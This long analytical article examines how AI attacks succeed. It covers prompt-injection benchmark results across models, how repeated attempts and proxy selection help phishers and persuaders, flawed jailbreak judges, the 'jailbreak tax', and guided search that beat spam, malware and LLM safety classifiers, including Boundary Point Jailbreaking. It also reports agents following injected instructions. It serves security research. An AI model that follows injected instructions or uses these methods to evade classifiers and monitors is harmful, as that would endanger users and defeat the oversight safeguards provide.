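| GPT-5.6 Sol, first version | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Fable 5.1, larger version | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5, larger version | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, larger version | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

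Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to the launch announcement quoted in Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Why 15 attempts achieve less than predicted

Rounding can explain some of the differences in the table. A rate printed as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, for which the formula predicts 2.2% within 15 attempts, close to the 2.0% measured for Opus 5. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. The formula then predicts roughly 1% within 15 attempts, so there may be no gap between the predicted and measured rates.

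Rounding can't explain the result for Sol, because any single-attempt rate that rounds to 3.1% predicts at least 37%, nearly twice the measured 20%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, and many of the successes are repeats on the same ones.

Both figures would result if each attempt had a 14% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt would then be 3.1%, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 19.7% of scenarios. The 14% and 22% are assumptions chosen to fit the results, and Sol's real scenarios are unlikely to divide so neatly.

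The tests of Opus 5 on a graphical interface show this concentration. According to Anthropic, Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of its attempts succeeded when the model used extended reasoning. That is about 15 successes out of 2,800, all in the same scenario. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, Shade would have broken about nine of the 14 on average.

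Opus 4.8 showed a similar pattern in coding. Although 7.03% of all attempts succeeded, all 200 attempts failed in 17 of the 40 scenarios. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, the probability of all 200 failing in even one scenario would have been far below one in a thousand.

Because the curve depends on the mixture, results for one and 15 attempts aren't enough to predict results for hundreds. Under the mixture suggested above for Sol, the chance of a successful attack never exceeds 22%, however many attempts the attacker makes. A Beta distribution with α = 0.148 and β = 4.63 fits the same two measurements but predicts about 44% after 200 attempts. That difference would matter to a company that deployed the model for a year.

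Uneven difficulty also gives little protection when an attacker can reach many agents. The attacker can put one malicious instruction on a public web page or send it to 1,000 inboxes, and every agent that reads it gives the attacker another attempt. At an average success rate of 0.4%, 1,000 readings would produce four successes on average. The actual number could vary widely, because an instruction that worked on one agent would probably work on others with the same model and a similar task.

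### The limits of a fixed set of attacks

A benchmark of known attacks gives every model the same test, but the attacks don't change when they fail. The first version had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, or about 40 for each. If all the attacks for a scenario fail, the result shows that the model resists them, but it doesn't directly measure the chance that somebody will find another that works.

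Updating the set of attacks can change the result considerably. The success rate within 15 attempts on Opus 5 rose from 2.0% on the first version to 4.8% on the larger one, with no change to the model. The new attacks may not account for the whole difference, because classifiers in the second test sent some requests to Opus 4.8 instead, as they do for ordinary users. Anthropic found no sign that this rerouting made Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 less robust on the benchmark, but gave no such comparison for Opus 5.

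An attacker trained on the task can do far better. Gray Swan trained an attacker called Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios. In the July tests, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 with extended reasoning and broke 13 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 91% of attempts on Opus 5 and broke all 40 scenarios.

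Extra safeguards that look for injected instructions lowered the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. On Fable 5.1, the safeguards lowered the rate from 57% to 13%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36.

The test gives the attacker unusual advantages. Shade trained on the scenarios used to test it, and it could make 200 attempts without losing an account. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents fail in everyday use. They are better evidence that the earlier low scores depended on the attacks in the test as much as on the model. The 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding also depends on both.

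Testing only newly invented attacks also makes scores harder to interpret, because a score can change when either the model or the attacker changes. Running an old and a new attacker side by side helps to separate the two effects. When Anthropic did this for coding, the ranking of its models changed with the attacker. With the older attacker, 2.68% of attempts succeeded on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. With the newer, stronger attacker, the rates were 91% for Opus 5 and 57% for Fable 5.1.

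### Which model was attacked?

The results for Fable 5.1 are also difficult to interpret because another model often answered. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possibly related to cyberattacks, they can pass it to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, they passed on about 64% of the requests. Every successful attack came from a reply by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

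Fable 5.1 had no recorded failures, but the classifiers decided which requests it answered and may have diverted the attacks that would have worked to the second model. A tester would have to send the diverted attacks to Fable 5.1 as well to find out whether it can resist them. For someone using the product, a breach through the second model does the same damage. The classifiers were a protective measure, yet they moved many requests to a model with thousands of recorded failures. Anthropic says that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

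Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Gray Swan found that some tests labelled as running without extended reasoning had left it on. For Opus 5 on a graphical interface, the reported attack success rate without extended reasoning rose from 0.39% to 3.57% after the correction, and the number of broken scenarios rose from one to four out of 14. The corrected test also used the classifiers that divert requests, so the setting may not explain the entire increase.

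### Comparing companies

In the published figures, Anthropic's models did much better than other companies' models. On the first version of the benchmark, the best model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. On the larger version it was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. However, Anthropic selected and published these comparisons, and the test conditions were not the same for every company.

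In the first comparison, Gray Swan tested Claude models without additional safeguards. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. These could make those models look stronger than they are on their own, so the difference in testing doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. In the second comparison, the Claude models ran with the classifiers that can divert requests, but without protection aimed specifically at prompt injection.

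The way the attacks were collected could bias the results in either direction. Competitors adapt their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models tend to do worse on a benchmark built from the entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the competition behind the first version, and Anthropic warned that its result was not directly comparable. For the larger version, Anthropic reported only models that had not been targets. Selecting attacks that work on several models also favours general weaknesses, so an attack that works only on one company's model is unlikely to be included.

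The kind of task also affects the comparison. For Fable 5.1, 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts when the agent used a graphical interface, compared with 0.3% in coding and none when it used other software tools. An overall average therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of scenarios. It is of little use to a company that uses agents only for coding, and it understates the risk for one that lets them operate a desktop.

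Even models from the same company can rank differently from one test to another. On the first version of the benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19% of attempts against Sonnet 5, compared with 91% against Opus 5. It still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios on Sonnet 5, so the large difference per attempt became a small one after 200 attempts.

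A benchmark can also leave out the route that an attacker would use. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation reported in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). According to the same summary, however, it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Web pages reach the model marked as tool output, whereas pasted text arrives as part of the user's request, so the model has to work out from the wording which instructions to obey. An attacker whose hidden instructions fail on web pages could try them in a document that someone is likely to paste.

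## What does the attacker select against, and what if it is a poor guide?

The prompt injection tests could measure success directly, because an agent that carries out a hidden instruction has done what the attacker wanted. Attackers often can't measure success before they act. A phisher who wants to pick the best of 100 drafts before sending any has to rank them by a proxy, such as the score from a copy of the spam filter or a language model's guess at how a reader will react. Selection finds the draft that does best on the proxy, which helps the attacker only as far as proxy scores match real success.

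### How much selection gains

Give each draft a proxy score and a true score, where the true score is how well the draft would serve the attacker's goal. Both scores count standard deviations above or below the average draft. The correlation between them, ρ, is 1 if the proxy ranks drafts perfectly and 0 if it ranks them no better than chance. If the scores are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a draft with proxy score S has the true score

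T = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) · e

Here e is random variation that has nothing to do with the proxy. Choosing the draft with the highest S doesn't favour any particular value of e, which therefore still averages zero. The expected true score of the chosen draft is

E[T] = ρ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the gain for two assumed correlations.

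| Drafts, n | m(n) | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 |

Each extra draft adds less and less, because m(n) grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of n. Going from 100 to 10,000 drafts takes the attacker 100 times as much work but multiplies the gain by only about 1.5. Getting twice the gain of 100 drafts would take about two million drafts.

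A better proxy can help an attacker more than many extra drafts. Ten drafts gain 0.92 standard deviations when ρ is 0.6, while an attacker with a ρ of 0.3 would need almost 600 drafts to match that. With a perfect proxy, three drafts would gain more than 100 drafts do at ρ = 0.3.

Suppose a draft passes a filter only if its true score is above 2.33, which 1% of drafts achieve. If ρ is 0.3, an attacker who writes 100 drafts and sends only the one that scores highest on the proxy has about a 5% chance of passing. Writing 10,000 drafts raises the chance to about 11%, while writing 100 with a ρ of 0.6 raises it to about 16%. If the attacker sent all 100 drafts, the chance that at least one passes would be 63%. A weak proxy is therefore a poor substitute for real attempts when failed attempts have no consequences. It is more useful to someone who gets only one chance, such as a phisher writing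 to a single executive.

The gain also depends on how much the drafts differ. If σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true quality in practical units, such as percentage points of opinion change, the gain in those units is ρ · σ · m(n). If a generator writes nearly the same thing every time, σ is small and so is the gain, however good the proxy is.

The assumption of normality is most doubtful at the extremes, which is where selection operates. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is gibberish that the proxy scores above every sensible draft. An attacker with ten drafts has a 1% chance of choosing gibberish. With 1,000 drafts the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. Beyond some point, more drafts make the result worse, because the highest-scoring draft is more likely to be one of the proxy's mistakes.

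### A copied email filter

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that copied Proofpoint's Email Protection, a commercial email filter, using the filter's own scores. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the filter left these scores in email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see.

The researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected its scores, and trained a neural network to predict one of those scores from the words in an email. That score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They chose it because it was related to the filter's other scores, including those for spam and phishing.

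Once they had the copy, they could test emails on it without sending anything. They searched it for the words that raised or lowered the score, then used what they learned to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter. The copy didn't account for word order, so it can't have matched the original closely, but it only had to predict which changes would improve the score.

Numerical scores made the copying easier, because an attacker who sees a score can tell that a change helped even when the verdict stays the same. With only a yes or no, the attacker has to search in a different way.

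Accounts differ on how much the attack achieved. MITRE ATLAS describes the emails as bypassing the system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the copied score was an interim result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. Neither account includes how many of the emails would have reached an inbox, so the best-supported conclusion is that the emails scored better on one part of the filter.

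The dispute shows how quickly a chain of proxies can weaken. The copy predicted an interim score, which partly predicted whether the whole system would block the email. If the scores are jointly normal and the copy is related to delivery only through the interim score, the two correlations multiply. With assumed correlations of 0.9 between the copy and the interim score and 0.5 between the interim score and delivery, the copy's correlation with delivery is only 0.45. Whatever the numbers, the product cannot exceed the weaker of the two correlations.

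The fix stopped outsiders from collecting scores. They had been able to do this, without any employee seeing the emails, by writing to addresses that didn't exist. When a customer's system accepted such an email, another server further along could return it to the sender with the score headers attached. Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, which stops these emails before they reach that server. Customers could also remove the score headers, with no effect on filtering.

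Neither measure would disable a copy somebody had already trained. Proofpoint pointed out that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, which would make a copy out of date. That helps only if the updates change the patterns the copy has learned, and many words typical of spam one week are probably still typical the next.

Other cases in the catalogue show that transfer varies. In 2021 researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, trained a copy of one of the company's malware detectors on that detector's verdicts. They altered malicious files until the copy passed them, and most of the altered files also evaded the real detector. MITRE ATLAS reports that the phishing pages with altered images that investigators found in a commercial detector's logs fooled the component that recognises imitations of a brand's logo, but other components flagged them. An attacker who had tested the pages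 only against a copy of the logo component would have wrongly expected them to evade the whole detector.

### A model of the reader

People are harder to copy than filters, because they don't attach scores to their replies and they differ from one another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured what selection can achieve with a proxy for people. Almost 77,000 UK adults took part in three experiments. In the main conditions, participants discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The measure of persuasion was the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group.

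Two of the experiments included selection. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores possible outputs, on 56,283 earlier conversations with GPT-4o to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in the other, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect.

Selection increased the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Selection helped much less with models that leading developers had already trained for conversation, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Their average gain was 0.63 points, with no detectable gain in the experiment with 12 candidates and a gain of 0.80 points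 in the one with 20.

The extra candidates can explain little of the difference between the two experiments. The expected maximum, m(n), is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, an increase of 15%. The formula applies only loosely here because each reply changes the rest of the conversation. The two experiments also used different sets of models.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' own models gained less because their replies were more alike (a smaller σ in the formula), which left the reward model with less to choose from. A lower ρ would have the same effect but seems less likely, because the reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and there is no obvious reason it would judge that kind of reply worse than Llama's.

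Selection could probably have achieved more. All the candidates at a given turn came from the same instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among replies written under different instructions would work better. Changing the instructions also helped without any selection. Models told to use facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. That is about the same as the gain from selection on the Llama models, but it required generating only one reply per turn.

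The researchers also tried to improve the proxy by giving the reward model information about each participant, including age, politics and initial opinion. This and two other ways of personalising the conversation gained 0.43 points on average, and none gained more than one point in any experiment. Knowing more about the target did not produce a much better proxy here, though a better one is valuable in theory.

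With the Llama models, selection added about one checkable claim to each conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model predicted changes in opinion, so it did not penalise claims for being false.

However, false claims don't appear to have been persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it did not become more persuasive. More likely, the reward model favoured replies packed with claims, and some of the additional claims were wrong. The loss of accuracy matters to a campaign with a reputation to protect, but it matters to a fraudster only if the target checks the claims.

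Most targets may not notice false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the other side had lied. An attacker who replaced the reward model with real people's reactions would therefore still not select for truth.

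An immediate change of opinion can also be a poor guide to the later effect the persuader wants. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A campaign that selects messages by their immediate effect could choose the wrong ones for an election months away. A phisher needs the effect to last only a few minutes but wants the target to click, and neither study measured clicks.

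The 2026 study also selected among human persuaders. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 members of the public tried to change other people's opinions, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. Those who took part moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for persuaders recruited at random.

Selection may account for only about half of that difference. The researchers estimate that true ability among persuaders of the same kind had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the contestants varied that much, the best tenth by true ability would average only 1.2 points above the mean of all contestants. The remainder could come from chance, or from the practice, four days' notice and larger bonuses that the selected group also had. Using an AI instead of randomly recruited people raised the effect by 8.2 points, far more than selecting the best people did.

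### Judges that approve useless answers

An attacker trying to jailbreak a chatbot also needs a proxy if there are too many replies to read. Attackers usually use an automated judge like those researchers use to measure jailbreaks, so its errors can mislead both groups.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks against three small models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96%). A classifier trained on human preferences counted 94 successes, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were counted four (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight according to the first two judges and last according to the third.

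Many of the apparent successes were misunderstandings. The researchers reviewed the 50 replies that the classifier's scoring method had selected from one model, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal but were useless to an attacker.

For an attack that hides the request inside a fictional story, the language model counted 56 successes in 150 cases and the classifier counted none, so the language model was not simply the stricter judge. People would need to label a sample of the replies independently to show which judge is wrong.

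Repeated attempts make the errors more serious. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated each request 100 times, the refusal-phrase test found a success on every request, the classifier on 80%, and the language model on half. An informal review by hand found successes on about 42%, so the refusal-phrase test, the crudest judge, more than doubled the apparent success rate.

A small error rate is enough to cause this. If a judge wrongly approves 1% of useless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of approving at least one out of 50. Nguyen and colleagues use the 1% rate as an illustration, not a measurement. In practice, a judge may repeat the same mistake on certain requests. For a given average error rate, that would concentrate the false successes on fewer requests, for the same reason that uneven difficulty slows real attacks.

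The attacker's difficulty is slightly different, because the attacker needs only one good answer. If one reply in 1,000 is useful, and the judge approves 90% of useful replies and 1% of useless ones, then out of 100,000 replies it approves 90 useful ones and 999 useless ones. An attacker who stops at the first approved reply has only about a one in 12 chance of having a useful one. Generating more replies doesn't improve those odds, because the useful share of approved replies stays the same.

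A stronger filter makes the judge's approval less reliable. If one reply in 10,000 is useful and the judge stays the same, about one approved reply in 112 is useful. The attacker needs ten times as many attempts and must also read about nine times as many approved replies for each useful one.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a good answer. An attacker who asks for a computer program can run it to see whether it works, but one who asks for instructions in an unfamiliar field may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently, and then has no reliable way to choose among 12 approved replies.

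The measured success rate depends heavily on how researchers define success. Zhang and colleagues counted successful attacks on 67, 22 and 15 of 100 requests for three models, but only 24, 8 and 1 when success required operationally useful details.

When the same judge guides an attack and scores it, the attack may also get better at passing that judge without becoming more useful. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one of the judges was a language model that also wrote the rewordings for a persuasion attack. It rated that attack successful on every request to one target model, while the classifier rated it successful on 18%. The researchers can't say how much of the difference comes from the model's double role, and they recommend an independent judge for the final score.

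### Are jailbroken answers any good?

Even a genuine attempt to answer may be wrong. Researchers can't easily check the quality of harmful instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, on subjects such as biology and mathematics. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%, a loss they call the jailbreak tax.

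The loss is much smaller on stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5, a small model, to Opus 4.6, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The 92% figure was a worst case on other models and tasks, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how fast the loss has shrunk. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they answered the same questions.

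Part of the explanation is that most of the jailbreaks disguised the question with a cipher. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they could not answer it correctly. A stronger model can decode it and still have enough capacity left to work on the answer.

The remaining loss was greater for questions that required more reasoning. On average across the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the set that depended most on reasoning and by 12.0% on the set that depended mostly on recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive, because they had just five sets of questions and these differed in other ways too.

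These results weaken the argument that a jailbreak does little harm because the answers are poor. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 that could reason at length was more accurate on all five sets than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, an older and less capable model. An attacker can therefore do better with a degraded answer from a strong model than with a normal answer from a weaker one. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a leading model is safe.

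Longer tasks may still be an exception. In a preliminary agentic test of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average. An early mistake in a long task can spoil the later steps. Repeating the task would recover some of that loss, but only if the attacker can tell which run went well.

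## Can automated search beat a classifier that only says yes or no?

An attacker can generate candidates by blind sampling, where earlier results don't affect the next candidate, or by guided search, where the attacker uses each result to decide what to try next. The random misspellings that Hughes and colleagues used are an example of blind sampling. Guided search can be far faster, but only if some failed attempts look more promising than others.

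A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, so someone who tries them in random order needs about five billion attempts on average. If the lock showed how many dials were correct, they could change one dial at a time, keep the changes that raised the count, and open it in fewer than 100 attempts. An ordinary lock only opens or stays shut, so every wrong combination looks the same and a guided search can't tell which changes bring it closer to the right one.

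### When every attempt fails

A strong filter puts the attacker in the same position as someone facing an ordinary lock. If it blocks every attempt, blind sampling finds nothing to keep and a guided search can't tell which candidate came closest. Information theory gives a measure of the problem. If a candidate passes with probability p, the average information in a yes-or-no answer is

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

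When p is 1%, each answer carries about 0.08 bits, so an attacker needs about 12 answers to learn one bit. When p is one in a million, the attacker needs nearly 50,000, and when p is zero, the answers carry no information.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, make a similar point with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. If F is how well a candidate does and w is the weight that selection gives it, one round of selection changes the average of F by

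ΔF = Cov(w, F) / w̄

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much w and F rise and fall together, and w̄ is the average weight. If the filter blocks every candidate, F is zero for all of them, so the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. The search then drifts at random and does little better than blind sampling.

### Spam filters

Spam filters of the early 2000s were much weaker, and a spammer could learn a great deal from their answers. To measure how much, Lowd and Meek trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, 2005). Both filters added up a weight for each word, so a spammer could disguise a message by adding words typical of legitimate email.

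The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test emails in brackets.

| Feedback and search | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| Yes-or-no answers, short search | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Yes-or-no answers, long search | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

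Without feedback from the filter, the spammer had to guess which words would help by comparing public collections of spam and ordinary English. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter at the same false positive rate, but it was easier to beat once the spammer could test messages on it.

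Lowd and Meek also noted that a strong filter limits the spammer, because one whose messages are always blocked learns very little. Their best remedy was to retrain the filters on altered spam, which restored almost all the lost accuracy. They assumed, and said they hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### Malicious PDFs

Researchers later applied guided search to malicious software, where the attacker has to change a file without breaking it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, started with 500 malicious PDF files that two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, both detected. Their program repeatedly made random changes to each file and kept the most promising versions. It opened each version on an isolated computer to check that the attack still worked.

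For each of the 500 files, the program found a working version that evaded PDFrate, and it did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, the search took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion. In their own test, the strongest attack they could think of, which was much weaker than the automated search, had raised the number of malicious files Hidost missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

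Much of the weakness came from relying on superficial clues. For example, most malicious PDFs in the training data contained no fonts, so PDFrate treated fonts as a sign that a file was harmless. The two classifiers also shared some weaknesses, so an attacker could practise on Hidost to evade PDFrate. Versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but versions found against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two.

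Both classifiers gave Xu and colleagues a numerical score, which many attackers don't get. They suggested that hiding the score might make their method infeasible, but doubted it would stop an attacker who could guess what the classifier looked for.

A year later, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, attacked the same two kinds of classifier with the same 500 files, using only yes-or-no answers. They also evaded detection with every file, with as little as one-eightieth of the effort needed by a program that made random changes until one worked. When they made Hidost stricter and allowed at most 2,500 queries (items sent to the classifier for a verdict), their guided search succeeded on 62% of files and random changes on 8%.

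Dang and colleagues' method even did better than the one that used scores. They say this is because their search also learned from the check that a file still worked, and because a classifier's score can be a poor measure of how close a file is to evading it. The defender therefore gained little by hiding the score, because the attacker could still learn from a check that the defender didn't control.

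### Images

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced a method for attacking image classifiers that needs only the label the classifier assigns to a picture. On standard tasks, it fooled classifiers with changes about as small as those made by methods that use a model's internal calculations. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) studied attacks limited to fewer than 1,000 queries to the classifier.

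In the 2017 method, the attacker starts with a picture that already fools the classifier and gradually makes it more like the original. The attacker can measure the remaining difference without the classifier. Davies and colleagues point out that jailbreaking has no such convenient measure. The classifier either blocks a harmful request or lets it through, so the attacker can't tell how close a blocked version came to passing.

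Attackers can also train a substitute model on the target's labels and then attack the substitute, as *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes. Pearce and Landers used scores to build their copy of an email filter, but the approach doesn't require them.

### The search against Claude and GPT-5

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported that automated search had beaten two of the strongest filters in public use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier. Anthropic's classifiers are separate models that monitor exchanges with Claude and block harmful ones. OpenAI's similarly screens requests to GPT-5. In about 3,700 hours of organised attempts on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, people had found only one universal jailbreak, meaning one that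 works across many harmful requests.

Davies and colleagues tested both systems in November 2025, using questions about the misuse of biology. They could see only whether a classifier had flagged an exchange. Their search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, turned these yes-or-no answers into a graded measure of which candidates were improving.

| | Anthropic's classifiers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI's input classifier (GPT-5) |
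|---|---|---|
| Queries used by the search | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts per question, averaged | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how well the answers supplied specific technical details, so 25.5% doesn't mean a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The averages also leave out empty replies, so they overstate what a typical attempt produced. With basic further prompting, the average for Sonnet 4.5 rose to 68%, and the best-of-50 figure to 80.4%. An attacker who got past the classifier therefore still had to draw out a full answer.

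The two columns don't show which company had the better defence, because the researchers used a different set of questions for each company and Anthropic's classifiers could block the answer as well as the question.

The search produced text that an attacker could reuse. The researchers developed it on a small number of questions, but it worked on many others. The jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found seldom worked a second time, so an attacker would have to start again for the next question. The cost of a universal jailbreak is spread over every question it works on, so a $330 search used for 1,000 questions would add 33 cents to the cost of each.

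Blind sampling failed in the same study, but only in a test on a much simpler filter. That filter was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model instructed to act as a classifier. In the three runs shown, guided search beat it in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while randomly generated text did not. A simplified version of the guided search also worked but took about five times as long on average.

Blind sampling probably wouldn't do better against the stronger classifiers, though Davies and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also varied only text added to the request, whereas Hughes and colleagues varied the request itself and mainly targeted the model's own tendency to refuse. The failed test therefore provides little evidence about whether the Hughes attack still works on models without separate classifiers.

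### What the attack depended on

The queries were cheap, but they were only a small part of what the attack required. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it, and they withheld important details from the published paper. After watching experienced research engineers try to implement the method from the paper alone, they concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers with less time and smaller budgets.

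The researchers also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The search triggered many flags, which would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. An attacker without this exemption would need many accounts or a way to avoid attention, so $330 is closer to a minimum than to a realistic price.

The search automated only the part of the attack that beat the classifier. Claude and GPT-5 are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers got past that training with a simple jailbreak that people had already found, though AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

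The results also apply to the defences as they stood in November 2025. The researchers told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and developed measures against it.

Some of these qualifications will last longer than others. Most of the months of research only has to be done once, and everyone else would need far less time if somebody released working software. Each new search triggers flags again, so they protect a provider for as long as it acts on them. An attacker who receives a finished jailbreak from someone else avoids both the research and the flags until the provider blocks that jailbreak.

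### What has happened since

In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had run the search again, and that a single run against the company's deployed classifiers had produced 135 working pieces of text. They added one of these, picked at random, to each of 25 harmful biology questions and scored the exchanges with the latest version of the classifier. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges passed, depending on the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6).

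The jailbreak tax offered little protection here. Under the attack, each of the three models lost less than 5% of its normal accuracy on harmless science questions. Text that evaded the classifier better did no more damage to the answers, so a defender can't count on stronger attacks producing worse answers. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks in the study hardly ever got past the classifier. The best of them passed 84% of the time on two of the models, but those models lost 10% to 14% of their accuracy.

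This is strong evidence that the method still worked on the classifier several months after the original tests. It is weaker evidence about the complete defence, because the 92% to 100% figures don't account for bans or monitoring. The classifier would presumably also pass an exchange in which the model refused, so the figures may include some attempts that gave an attacker nothing useful. The test used only 25 questions, so the difference between 92% and 100% is two questions.

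Expert attackers have also broken newer models quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. For Claude Fable 5, it reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS presents these cases as part of a new era that Boundary Point Jailbreaking began. That connection is plausible, but CNAS gives no evidence that AISI used the method in either case, and a skilled team with years of practice might have worked as fast by hand.

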